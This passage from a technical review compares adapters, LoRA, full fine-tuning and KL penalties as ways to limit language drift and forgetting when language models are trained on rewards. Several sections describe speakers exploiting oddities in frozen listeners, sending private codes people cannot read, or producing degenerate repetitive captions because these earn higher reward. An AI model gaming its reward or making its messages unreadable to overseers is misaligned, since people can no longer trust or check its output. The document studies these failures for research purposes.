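The repeating run could account for the whole rise on photographs if the team counted each token equally, but not if it counted each run equally. A run that filled the 32-token limit would supply more than half of all the tokens. If each run counted equally, the other four must have averaged −3.1 or higher, even if the repeating run had a perfect score of zero, so they too would have improved on the original −4.46. The paper doesn't specify which method the team used.

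The run also shows a limit of the length penalty, which Singh and colleagues credit with preventing repetition in most runs. The penalty was ten times weaker for photographs than for clothing. Even for a 32-word caption, the penalty would have been only about 0.01, while the speaker's average advantage from separating the listeners had reached 0.16.

Reward training often changes both length and repetition, so neither version of the score is safe to use alone afterward. The whole-message score favours a speaker that has stopped forming sentences, and the per-token score favours one that repeats itself. Comparing messages with references of the same length reduces the first problem. Counting distinct words is more useful for the second, and such a count revealed the drifted speaker in Lee and colleagues' translation game.

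### Drift in meaning with the language model frozen

To check whether captions still matched the pictures, the team counted how often the captions named the right item of clothing or a synonym. For colours, they instead measured how much the speaker varied its colour words from picture to picture, because "blue and white" may be a fair description of cyan. This "colour diversity" drops to zero if the speaker calls everything red. It can't detect a consistent swap of red and blue, although the first listener would then start to fail.

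With the grayscale listener, colour diversity on clothing stayed about the same, at 0.014 before training and 0.015 after. The team then stopped having the listeners choose among four pictures and instead rewarded the speaker for the difference between the two listeners' match scores on the target alone. The adapter was the same size, and the language model and listeners were still frozen. The speaker used a colour word in every caption, but diversity fell to 0.005, and the team saw it give the same colour for every image. With the blurred listener, diversity fell to zero, although the speaker named the right item more often than under the original reward.

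This is probably because a wrong colour can lower the speaker's reward when there are distractors. If the target is a red dress and the speaker says "yellow", the first listener may pick a yellow shirt. Without distractors, a word that usually raises the first listener's score more than the second's can earn a reward whether or not it is true. This is semantic drift, even though the speaker's language model never changed, and it is the paper's best evidence that training only a small adapter isn't enough to prevent such drift.

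*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that a speaker can also learn to exploit oddities in a frozen listener's behaviour. Singh and colleagues may have seen this happen. With the grayscale listener, the speaker sometimes added the word "background" to a colour, and the second listener's accuracy fell below chance. They speculate that the word draws this listener towards pictures with more visible background.

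The paper also claims little pragmatic drift, but no people played the game. The word counts show that the captions mention relevant things, but they don't show that a person could use the captions to find the target. Singh and colleagues list human experiments as further work.

### The claim about training more parameters

The most direct support for training only a few parameters is in an appendix on training details. Singh and colleagues report that training an image encoder from scratch gave worse captioning results than training only the adapter. They believe that changing so few weights prevents the language from degenerating, and they write that in later experiments "finetuning more than just the adapter parameters led to more language drift".

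This sentence comes with no figures and doesn't specify which additional parameters were trained. The passage begins with the image encoder, so the comparison may not have involved unfreezing the language model at all. The paper also doesn't give the number of runs, the measure of drift, or the reward these speakers reached. A speaker with more trainable parameters may simply have learned faster and gone further in the same number of steps, or it may have needed a lower learning rate.

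The main text also says that adapting only a small part helps reduce drift, and cites Lee and colleagues, but their speakers were either fully trainable or completely fixed. The observation in the appendix is still some evidence, because it comes from people who watched the runs and chose their method accordingly. However, it is informal, and the published results include no comparison that tests it.

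Singh and colleagues don't credit the adapter alone for the mild drift they found. They list it with three other safeguards:

- The listeners are frozen, so they can't adapt to a private code.
- The length penalty discourages long and repetitive captions.
- The reward is contrastive, meaning that the listeners have to tell the target from distractors.

The team reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one element to see what it contributed, only for the last of these four safeguards. Some runs still degraded somewhat with all four in place, and the team suggests adding a KL penalty towards the original captioner.

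### Similar games with more trainable parameters

Other captioning experiments help us judge how much the adapter mattered. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, started with the version of ClipCap in which the language model, GPT-2, is trained. They then used REINFORCE to update all of GPT-2 and the network that produces the prefix. The reward was the log-probability that a frozen CLIP model assigned to the target among 100 images.

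For a captioner trained on Conceptual Captions, BLEU fell from 7.3 to 3.9 on that dataset but rose from 8.5 to 14.0 on COCO, where people had written plain descriptions. The captioner had moved away from the style of web captions, which are often vague, so the lower score on Conceptual Captions does not necessarily indicate drift. For example, one image of a boy in a pond had the original caption "digital art selected for the #", which the earlier captioner reproduced exactly.

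When people chose among ten similar images, they found the target 47.6% of the time with the reward-trained captions, 36.2% with captions from before reward training, and 42.8% with the original human captions. With 500 trials for each kind of caption, the improvement over the earlier captioner is clear, but the lead over human captions is only about one and a half standard errors.

So drift can stay mild without an adapter. Dessì and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000001, while Singh and colleagues used 0.0003 for their adapter. The rates aren't directly comparable because the models are so different, but very small training steps are another way to keep a model near its starting point.

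Freezing the model that provides the reward does not by itself prevent language drift either. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioner to maximise the similarity that CLIP computes between a caption and its image. It used no distractors and does not mention freezing the language part. With the new captions, a retrieval model ranked the right image first 42.5% of the time, up from 21.8%. But CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2, and one caption ended in "motion position area motionn". Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, also describe ungrammatical and repetitive captions as a typical result of CLIP-based rewards.

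The 2022 team repaired much of the damage by adding a grammar score to the reward. The score came from CLIP's text encoder, which they trained to distinguish real captions from versions with repeated, missing or shuffled words. CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and the retrieval model still ranked the right image first 35.8% of the time.

These studies differ in their models, learning rates and length of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward. Still, both captioners that kept their meaning had to distinguish a target from distractors, and both similarity rewards caused problems, including the one Singh and colleagues used when training only an adapter. The choice of reward may well have mattered more than the number of trainable parameters.

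### An adapter that needs the rest of the model to change

Adapters can also serve almost the opposite purpose. In *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020) began with speaker and listener models that had not been trained on any human language. The models developed their own code by playing a game with 256 candidate images per round. In tests with 128 candidates, the listeners identified the target image more than 99% of the time. The team then connected a listener to a speaker through a new adapter to form a translation model, which they trained on a small number of sentence pairs.

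Unlike in the usual method, the adapter and the rest of the model trained together. A regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, penalised the original parameters $w$ for moving away from their values $w^*$ after the game, but it did not apply to the adapter. At step $k$, it took one of two forms:

$$R_A(k) = \alpha\lambda^k\,\|w-w^*\|^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_B(k) = \frac{\alpha}{k}\,\|w-w^*\|^2$$

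Here $\lambda$ is a decay rate, unrelated to the length penalty above. Both penalties are annealed, so they weaken as training continues. With the team's settings of $\alpha$ = 5 and $\lambda$ = 0.998, the first penalty halves about every 350 steps.

The ablation reports BLEU scores for different combinations:

| Training | English to German, 500 pairs | English to German, 10,000 pairs | Romanian to English, 500 pairs | Romanian to English, 10,000 pairs |
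|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image game | 4.28 | 15.23 | 1.96 | 9.15 |
| No image game, adapter | 5.21 | 16.90 | 2.39 | 9.74 |
| Image game | 6.48 | 16.33 | 3.02 | 10.16 |
| Image game, $R_A$ | 3.79 | 16.13 | 1.57 | 7.20 |
| Image game, $R_B$ | 4.17 | 16.60 | 1.09 | 8.43 |
| Image game, adapter | 7.52 | 17.59 | 4.73 | 11.74 |
| Image game, adapter, $R_A$ | 8.21 | 19.93 | 4.49 | 12.03 |
| Image game, adapter, $R_B$ | 8.44 | 21.59 | 4.43 | 13.00 |

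The regulariser usually helped when the model had the adapter. Without the adapter, it lowered the score in most settings, and with only 500 pairs it cancelled the whole benefit of the image game. Li and colleagues conclude that the regulariser preserved what the agents had learned, while the adapter let the model adapt from images to translation. But part of the adapter's benefit may just come from the extra layers. With 500 English–German pairs, the adapter added 0.9 points to a model with no earlier training to preserve and 1.0 to the one that had played the game.

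A constant penalty could be harmful even with the adapter. With 29,000 English–German pairs, the strongest constant penalty reduced BLEU from 22.85 to 13.15. A much weaker one raised it to 24.50, and the annealed $R_B$ raised it to 25.92.

When Li and colleagues froze everything except the adapter, the BLEU score was zero. The frozen decoder had learned only an invented code, so no input from the adapter could make it produce German. Singh and colleagues could rely on an adapter alone because their language model had already learned the words for colours and clothes. None of the translation experiments measured language drift, and all of them trained models on correct translations instead of a reward, so they are not evidence that an adapter preserves a reward-trained model's English.

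## LoRA against full fine-tuning in large language models

Singh and colleagues remarked that training more than the adapter increased drift, but published no figures. Researchers have often compared training a small part of a large language model with training all of it. Nearly all of these comparisons are between LoRA, which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to frozen weights, and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

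Most of these comparisons use supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers instead of learning from a reward. Most also measure forgetting (the loss of abilities the base model had) rather than language drift. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model whose reasoning has become illegible may still pass a chemistry test.

### Learning less and forgetting less

The belief that LoRA protects a model from forgetting comes largely from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues. Its main result, as summarised in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), was that models trained with LoRA kept more of their earlier knowledge than fully fine-tuned models but improved less on the new task. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) cites the 2024 paper as the reason for using LoRA in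 all its supervised training, on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

A model that learns less would probably forget less under any method, so full fine-tuning might match LoRA's balance of learning and forgetting if the training were gentler. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* by training GPT-2 small on mathematics, instruction following and programming. They tried a range of learning rates for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and also evaluated checkpoints saved partway through training. They measured learning by the loss on new examples of the task and forgetting by the loss on OpenWebText, the collection they had used for pretraining.

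For every LoRA checkpoint, there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Higher LoRA ranks generally gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than lower ones, the opposite of what one would expect if the low-rank restriction reduced forgetting. The team found the same advantage for full fine-tuning when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics, in a set-up close to Biderman's.

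The advantage depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Full fine-tuning performed best with the optimizer used to pretrain the model and caused more forgetting with others.

Liu and colleagues could also reproduce the 2024 result. If they compared each method only at the learning rate where it learned most, LoRA learned less and forgot less. Their approximation for forgetting helps explain why the choice of learning rate matters so much:

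$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) - L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta$$

$L_{\text{pre}}$ is the loss on the pretraining text, $\theta_0$ the pretrained weights, $\Delta\theta$ the change that fine-tuning makes, and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves around $\theta_0$. There is no first-order term because pretraining has brought $L_{\text{pre}}$ close to a minimum. The loss on the new task isn't at a minimum, so for small changes it falls roughly in proportion to $\Delta\theta$. Halving the update therefore loses about half the learning but removes about three quarters of the forgetting.

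As an invented example, suppose that full fine-tuning gains 10 units on the new task and loses 4 on the old text, while LoRA gains 8 and loses 3, each at its best learning rate. Scaling the full update to 80% of its size would roughly match LoRA's gain of 8 but lose less, about 0.8² × 4, or 2.6. This approximation holds only for small updates. The formula depends on the size and direction of the change, not on the number of trainable parameters.

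The choice of learning rate can also affect which method seems to learn better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on classifying unsafe prompts, and full fine-tuning at first led by about 2 percentage points. After the researchers selected a rate for each method on separate data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07% over 15 runs each, a statistical tie. Most of the change came from LoRA, whose accuracy rose by 1.88 points.

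Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but not always. With some settings, LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices that didn't line up with the pretrained ones, and these directions caused the additional forgetting.

In the supervised result closest to language drift, Ghosh and colleagues found, according to He and colleagues, that instruction tuning with LoRA shifted the model's next-token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did. The shifts were concentrated in a few places, such as the beginnings of sentences. But the fully fine-tuned models also fitted the instruction data more closely, so LoRA's shift may be smaller at least partly because it learned less.

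### How much LoRA forgets

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, reports an unusually large advantage for LoRA in limiting forgetting. Pandey trained BERT-base, used here to classify text rather than generate it, on four language-understanding tasks in turn and measured how far accuracy on the first three fell after training on later ones. Over five runs, the average drop was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA. Full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%.

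These figures also indicate how much each method learned. For three of the four tasks, adding back the forgotten points gives the average accuracy just after training on each one, which is about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. Always giving the more common answer would also score about 60% on the standard validation sets for these tasks. LoRA may therefore have forgotten almost nothing because it had learned almost nothing. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, although LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning.

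Pandey also varied the share of parameters that stayed frozen. Forgetting remained high with 86.5% and 93.0% frozen and dropped sharply above about 95%. Few studies test several intermediate shares like this, but Pandey used the same learning rate throughout, so the models with the fewest trainable parameters may again have learned little.

Freezing more than 99% of a model certainly doesn't guarantee that it will keep its abilities. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on chat versions of Qwen2.5. Each adapter had less than 0.5% as many parameters as its base model and learned from 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. The team then averaged the results over five tasks with seven runs each. The general score is the average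 of six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following:

| Model size | General score before training | General points lost | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 2.6 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 2.9 |

After training, the largest model scored about 47.4, slightly below the smallest model before training. The larger models' scores fell more, even though their adapters were smaller relative to the model.

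Riemer and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning, which might have done worse still. They also chose one learning rate, 0.0001, from early runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, and it may have suited the other models less well. But when they added a KL penalty to the same adapters, the average loss fell from 15.4 points to as little as zero, depending on the penalty's strength. The number of trainable parameters stayed the same, so it can't explain the difference.

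Some of the lost points may reflect a change in style. The programming and instruction-following tests require the model to write whole answers, and a model just trained to write headlines might answer too briefly. Neither study measured how fluent the models' writing was, so their results are evidence about forgetting and only indirect evidence about drift.

### KL divergence predicts forgetting

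Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked what determines how much a model forgets. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy gradient method often used to train reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one against a baseline, the group's average reward.

The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward depended only on whether the attempt succeeded, and there was no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. For the language models, they measured those abilities with the six tests that Riemer and colleagues later adopted.

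With reinforcement learning, scores on the older tests hardly changed as the models improved on the new task. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on that task only by forgetting a lot, most clearly in mathematics.

To find out why, the team built a task small enough to train to completion many times. They first trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell whether a digit was odd or even, and if the digit was even, any even digit counted as a correct answer. Many different output distributions could therefore score 100%, much as players can win a referential game with many different messages. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

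The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on the *new* task, with the base model as $P$. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96), and models from both training methods fell on the same curve. Using the trained model as $P$ gave an $R^2$ of 0.93. Three measures of weight change gave only 0.34 to 0.58, because some large changes caused no forgetting and some small ones did. In the language models, KL divergence fit less well ($R^2$ = 0.71), which the team attributes to noise in the estimates.

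The choice of algorithm seemed to matter only through its effect on this divergence. In the digit task, the team calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. A network given supervised training on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on a reward-trained model's outputs matched that model's trade-off.

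Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the divergence is smaller because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples. Riemer and colleagues give KL penalties as a second reason, but Shenfeld's experiments used none. A version that trained only on the model's own correct answers, without pushing it away from wrong ones, behaved much like GRPO. The main comparison did not include LoRA, but its results suggest that training fewer parameters reduces forgetting only if it also reduces how far the outputs move.

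### Why reward training might stay close to the base model

The theoretical argument behind this result seems at first to conflict with the drift in communication games. Suppose the reward is always 1 for success and 0 for failure. Discarding the base model's failures and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among those that always succeed.

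For example, suppose a base model gives "the girl near the tree" a probability of 0.30 and "girl tree" 0.01, and that these two messages always lead the listener to the target while all others fail. Discarding the failures and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. The natural message is still 30 times as likely as the broken one, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to this kind of solution in an idealised setting.

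The brown dog example violates the theorem's assumption about the reward, because the broken message succeeded slightly more often than the natural one. The theorem therefore fits a fixed check of a final answer better than a listener whose success varies with the wording. Even with a fixed check, though, real training uses a limited number of samples.

The theorem also bears on how many parameters to train. It describes the end of training as

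$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^{*} \cap \Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model, $P^{*}$ contains all distributions that always succeed, and $\Pi$ contains those the model can represent. Training fewer parameters makes $\Pi$ smaller. But the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower than the minimum over a larger set that contains it. If the theorem held exactly, a restricted model that earned the full reward would end up at least as far from the base model as an unrestricted one.

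In the tree example, the closest fully successful distribution has a KL divergence of 1.17. If an adapter could reach full success only by sending the natural message 80% of the time and "girl tree" 20%, its divergence would be 1.38. Restricting the weights may therefore force a model to drift further to earn the same reward. The example doesn't predict that this will happen in practice, because real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions and training normally stops before the reward is perfect.

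### How far reinforcement learning moves the weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights exactly as they were, even when all of them are trainable, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. If so, full fine-tuning on a reward would already resemble training only a small part of the model.

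Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding explained the sparsity in their own experiments. They stored the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02. When they repeated the training in float32, which is more precise, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The updates also had full rank, so they weren't confined to a few directions as LoRA's are.

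*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book of experiments run on one or a few processors, also disputes the idea of a small subnetwork. Verma counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix, and no weight did in either a LoRA run or a full fine-tuning run. This shows that the changes were tiny, but not that they were evenly spread, because a sparse set of tiny changes would also fall below the threshold. The float32 experiment is better evidence against sparsity.

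Verma compared a 32-billion-parameter model after 100 steps of LoRA with a 14-billion-parameter model after 200 steps of full fine-tuning. Relative to the size of the weights, full fine-tuning moved them about seven times as far as LoRA. It also changed the embeddings and the output matrix, which LoRA left unchanged because it had no adapters there. The factor of seven is harder to interpret, because the runs also differed in model size and number of steps.

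The fully fine-tuned model lost much of its ability to solve hard problems in "thinking mode", in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer. Verma had trained the models on mathematics and tested them on AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Model | Training steps | AIME score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, untrained | none | 0.458 | ±0.025 |
| 14 billion, full fine-tuning | 200 | 0.222 | ±0.033 |
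| 14 billion, LoRA | 100 | 0.467 | ±0.025 |
| 14 billion, distillation | 200 | 0.475 | ±0.062 |
| 32 billion, LoRA | 100 | 0.525 | ±0.025 |

"Untrained" here means before the additional training, and distillation means training a model to match another model's outputs. Under full fine-tuning, the model got worse at difficult mathematics even though it was training on mathematics, and the drop was far larger than the variation between evaluation runs.

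Verma attributes the loss to the changes in the embeddings and output matrix. This may be right, but the runs also differed in other ways. The LoRA run on the 14-billion-parameter model stopped after half as many steps and used a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight. Verma acknowledges that the comparison as a whole isn't a controlled test of one factor. Full fine-tuning with only the embeddings and output matrix frozen would test the explanation more directly.

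Training every weight doesn't inevitably cause a loss this large, since full-rank reinforcement learning caused little forgetting in the *RL's Razor* experiments. Weight movement was also a poor predictor of forgetting in the digit task, so the factor of seven alone is weak evidence of which model's outputs changed more. The AIME scores measure whether the answers were right, and a model can lose accuracy while its reasoning remains readable.

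### LoRA can earn the same reward

Comparing drift fairly requires LoRA and full fine-tuning to learn the task equally well, and apparently they can. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues report in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026) that this held even at rank 1, but they point out that the lab studied LoRA's effect on reward, not whether it keeps a model close to its base model.

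The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning requires very little capacity, which fits the argument by Morris and colleagues that a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information per answer. The location of the adapters still mattered, because LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on other parts of the model, even with the same number of trainable parameters.

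*SRPO* (2026), which trains models to reason with the help of their own reflections, reports a similar result. Rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the 2024 AIME while training 1.3% as many parameters.

If LoRA training reaches the full reward, it has changed the model's output in whatever ways the reward requires, even if that includes drift. LoRA might still prevent some changes that the reward doesn't require, such as those caused by noisy updates, but finding that LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same reward can't show whether it does.

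LoRA doesn't guarantee stable training. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) used full fine-tuning for GRPO because LoRA had been unstable in preliminary experiments. *Structure Over Scale* describes a "rank collapse" in GRPO with moderate batch sizes, in which performance fell abruptly above a certain rank and didn't recover. That could mean a low rank protects against collapse, but it also means a model can fail completely even with most of its weights frozen.

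### Divergence from the base model in reinforcement learning

The idea that LoRA itself limits divergence in reinforcement learning dates back to at least 2023. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to follow instructions using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. The reward came from a second model trained on human preferences.

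A pool of AI judges compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Rank-8 LoRA with the usual KL penalty won 47.5% of comparisons, and LoRA without any penalty won 48.2%. A publicly released model that another team had fully fine-tuned with a penalty won 46.7%. In the same study, PPO made answers less factual, but LoRA largely avoided this.

Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA acts as a powerful regulariser, which would make the penalty less necessary. But they lacked the computing power for full fine-tuning, and they call experiments without the penalty on a fully trainable model "critical" to verifying the idea. A fully trainable model might also have kept its win rate without the penalty. A steady win rate also doesn't show that the outputs stayed close to the base model, since AI judges may choose answers that the base model would rarely have written.

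Rottman and colleagues looked at divergence directly. For a simplified one-layer model, they derived an upper bound on the KL divergence that increases with the LoRA rank $r$. Leaving out some small terms and constants, it has the form

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \lesssim u\,e^{u}, \qquad u = C\,(2\sqrt{r} + \sqrt{d} + \sqrt{k})^2, \qquad C = \eta\sqrt{k}\,G\,t\,(1 + \eta\sqrt{k}\,G)^t$$

where $d$ and $k$ are the dimensions of the weight matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the number of steps and $G$ limits the size of the gradients. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, going from rank 1 to rank 64 increases $u$ by about a third. Even rank 2,048, which no longer restricts the matrix at all, makes $u$ only 3.8 times as large as rank 1 does. Multiplying the learning rate by four has a greater effect, because $C$ grows faster than in proportion to it.

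So even in this theory, a low rank does not protect against a high learning rate or a long training run. The bound also assumes that both LoRA matrices start with random values, whereas LoRA normally starts $B$ at zero. Rottman and colleagues present the bound as qualitative intuition, not a numerical prediction for real models.

Their experiments support the general direction. Divergence increased with rank in short GRPO runs on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. LoRA also kept its accuracy on reasoning tasks without a KL penalty. They call the results exploratory and say that larger models, longer runs and other settings still need testing. Part of the increase in divergence could come from higher-rank adapters learning more of the task, unless all ranks earned the same reward.

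No published experiment appears to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning at equal reward and measure either the readability of the text or the trained model's KL divergence from the base model. Rottman and colleagues write that controlled comparisons isolating LoRA's effect on policies trained without a KL penalty "remain largely absent". Researchers could train models with both methods at several learning rates, save checkpoints throughout, and compare those that earn the same reward. If the rewards were not matched, the method that had learned less would probably look safer, as LoRA did in the BERT study.

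## Penalties and resets that hold the output near the base model

LoRA limits how a model's weights can change, which limits its outputs only indirectly. Other methods act on the outputs or on the course of training, and they work with any number of trainable parameters. The most common is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward for messages that are more likely under the trained model than under the base model.

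### The penalised reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were among the first to use the penalty on a large pretrained language model. They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. The reward $r$ came from a second model, which had learned from people's choices among four continuations. For a message $m$, the penalised reward is

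$$R(m) = r(m) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own messages, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the base model, with the trained model as $P$.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the output varied and keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the learned reward is reliable. It also has to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only the style. They write that maximising an automatic sentiment score without a constraint would produce incoherent text.

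Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences from the base model, so in some experiments the team adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per step to reach a target divergence. One target was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens. This is a large divergence, since a model could reach it by writing only the best one in 3,000 of the base model's continuations. Lazaridou's rerankers, by comparison, could never exceed 3.0 nats per message.

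### What the best penalised model looks like

If the model could represent any distribution, the one that maximises the average penalised reward would be

$$\pi^*(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates, is short. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(m)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

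The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence from $\pi^*$ is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

In the earlier example, the base model gives "a brown dog" a probability of 0.98 and "dog dog dog" 0.02, and their average rewards are 0.80 and 0.95. The penalty multiplies the base model's odds of the broken message by $e^{0.15/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Probability of "dog dog dog" | Mean reward | KL divergence from the base model |
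|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.803 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.813 | 0.06 |
| 0.02 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 3.7 |

The speaker hardly changes when $\beta$ is large, and almost always sends the broken message when $\beta$ is small. The two messages are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.039, but a developer would need to know the difference in reward to calculate that value in advance.

The penalty also helps a natural message recover. Suppose "a brown dog" has fallen to 2% probability and the two rewards have become equal. Without a penalty, the expected gradient is zero and the message stays rare. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the penalised reward for "a brown dog" is 0.78 higher, and the gradient towards it is about five times what a reward advantage of 0.15 would give. In a game where the listener is also learning, the penalty favours English over private codes that would work equally well.

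Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(m)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Without the penalty, the optimum gives all the probability to the highest-reward messages, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They attribute the fluency and variety of text from such training to the penalty, because methods that approach a target distribution without maximising a reward also work well. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far offers little guidance on choosing training settings.

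With the penalty, training moves the model toward the closest distribution to $\pi^*$ that it can represent, and an adapter leaves fewer distributions available. If $\pi^*$ itself favours a broken message, the adapter adds no incentive to avoid it.

Combining the penalty with an adapter saves memory, because turning the adapter off gives the base model's probabilities. Full fine-tuning requires a second copy of the model, which takes about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The penalty can matter more than the adapter's size, as it did for forgetting in the experiments by Riemer and colleagues.

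### Rare and subtle changes

KL divergence is an average, so a low value can hide a large change in a few cases. Suppose that kites appear in one picture in 1,000, and that the speaker now always writes "spoon" for them, a word the base model would have written with probability 0.001. The divergence is 6.9 nats for those pictures but adds only 0.007 to the average. A developer watching the average would probably miss the change, and a rule that adjusts $\beta$ to reach a target divergence would probably not correct it.

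Rarity doesn't make the swap more worthwhile, though, because it reduces the kite pictures' share of the average reward as much as their share of the average penalty. With $\beta$ = 0.1, "spoon" is the better choice only if it raises the reward on those pictures by about 0.7. A rare change can therefore persist despite the penalty if it raises the reward enough where it occurs, and the average divergence will not show it.

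Subtle changes can be much cheaper. Suppose that the target shows a kite beside a tree, the distractor shows one beside a pond, and the base model gives these probabilities to three captions of the target:

- "a girl is flying a kite": 0.40
- "a girl is holding a kite": 0.40
- "a girl is standing by a tree": 0.02

If the pair has come to use "flying" for trees and "holding" for ponds, the first and third captions both succeed. Because their rewards are equal, the optimal speaker keeps the base model's ratio between them and sends the private signal 20 times as often as the caption a person would understand. The penalty here favours pragmatic drift because it lowers the score of unlikely messages whether or not they are misleading. The KL-penalised speaker in Lazaridou's captioning game did better with its partner than with people, which fits this explanation.

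Because of the direction in which the divergence is measured, a model can also lose a good deal of its range with only a small penalty. If it stops using a phrase that made up 5% of the base model's output and keeps everything else in proportion, the divergence is only 0.05 nats.

### Whether reasoning training keeps the penalty

Recent experiments on reasoning differ in whether they penalize the model for drifting from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) trained without a penalty. Morris and colleagues (2026) used no penalty in one set-up and a small one in another. Rottman and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA kept its accuracy on reasoning tasks without a penalty. These are research experiments, so they are weak evidence of what the largest laboratories do.

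One reason to drop the penalty is that it is less necessary when the reward is verifiable. A learned reward model may give high scores to strange text unlike its training data, but a program that compares the final answer with the correct one stays accurate however strange the reasoning becomes. This argument doesn't address whether the text before the answer stays readable. Another reason is that the penalty discourages text the base model would rarely write, some of which the trained model may need, such as long checks of its own work.

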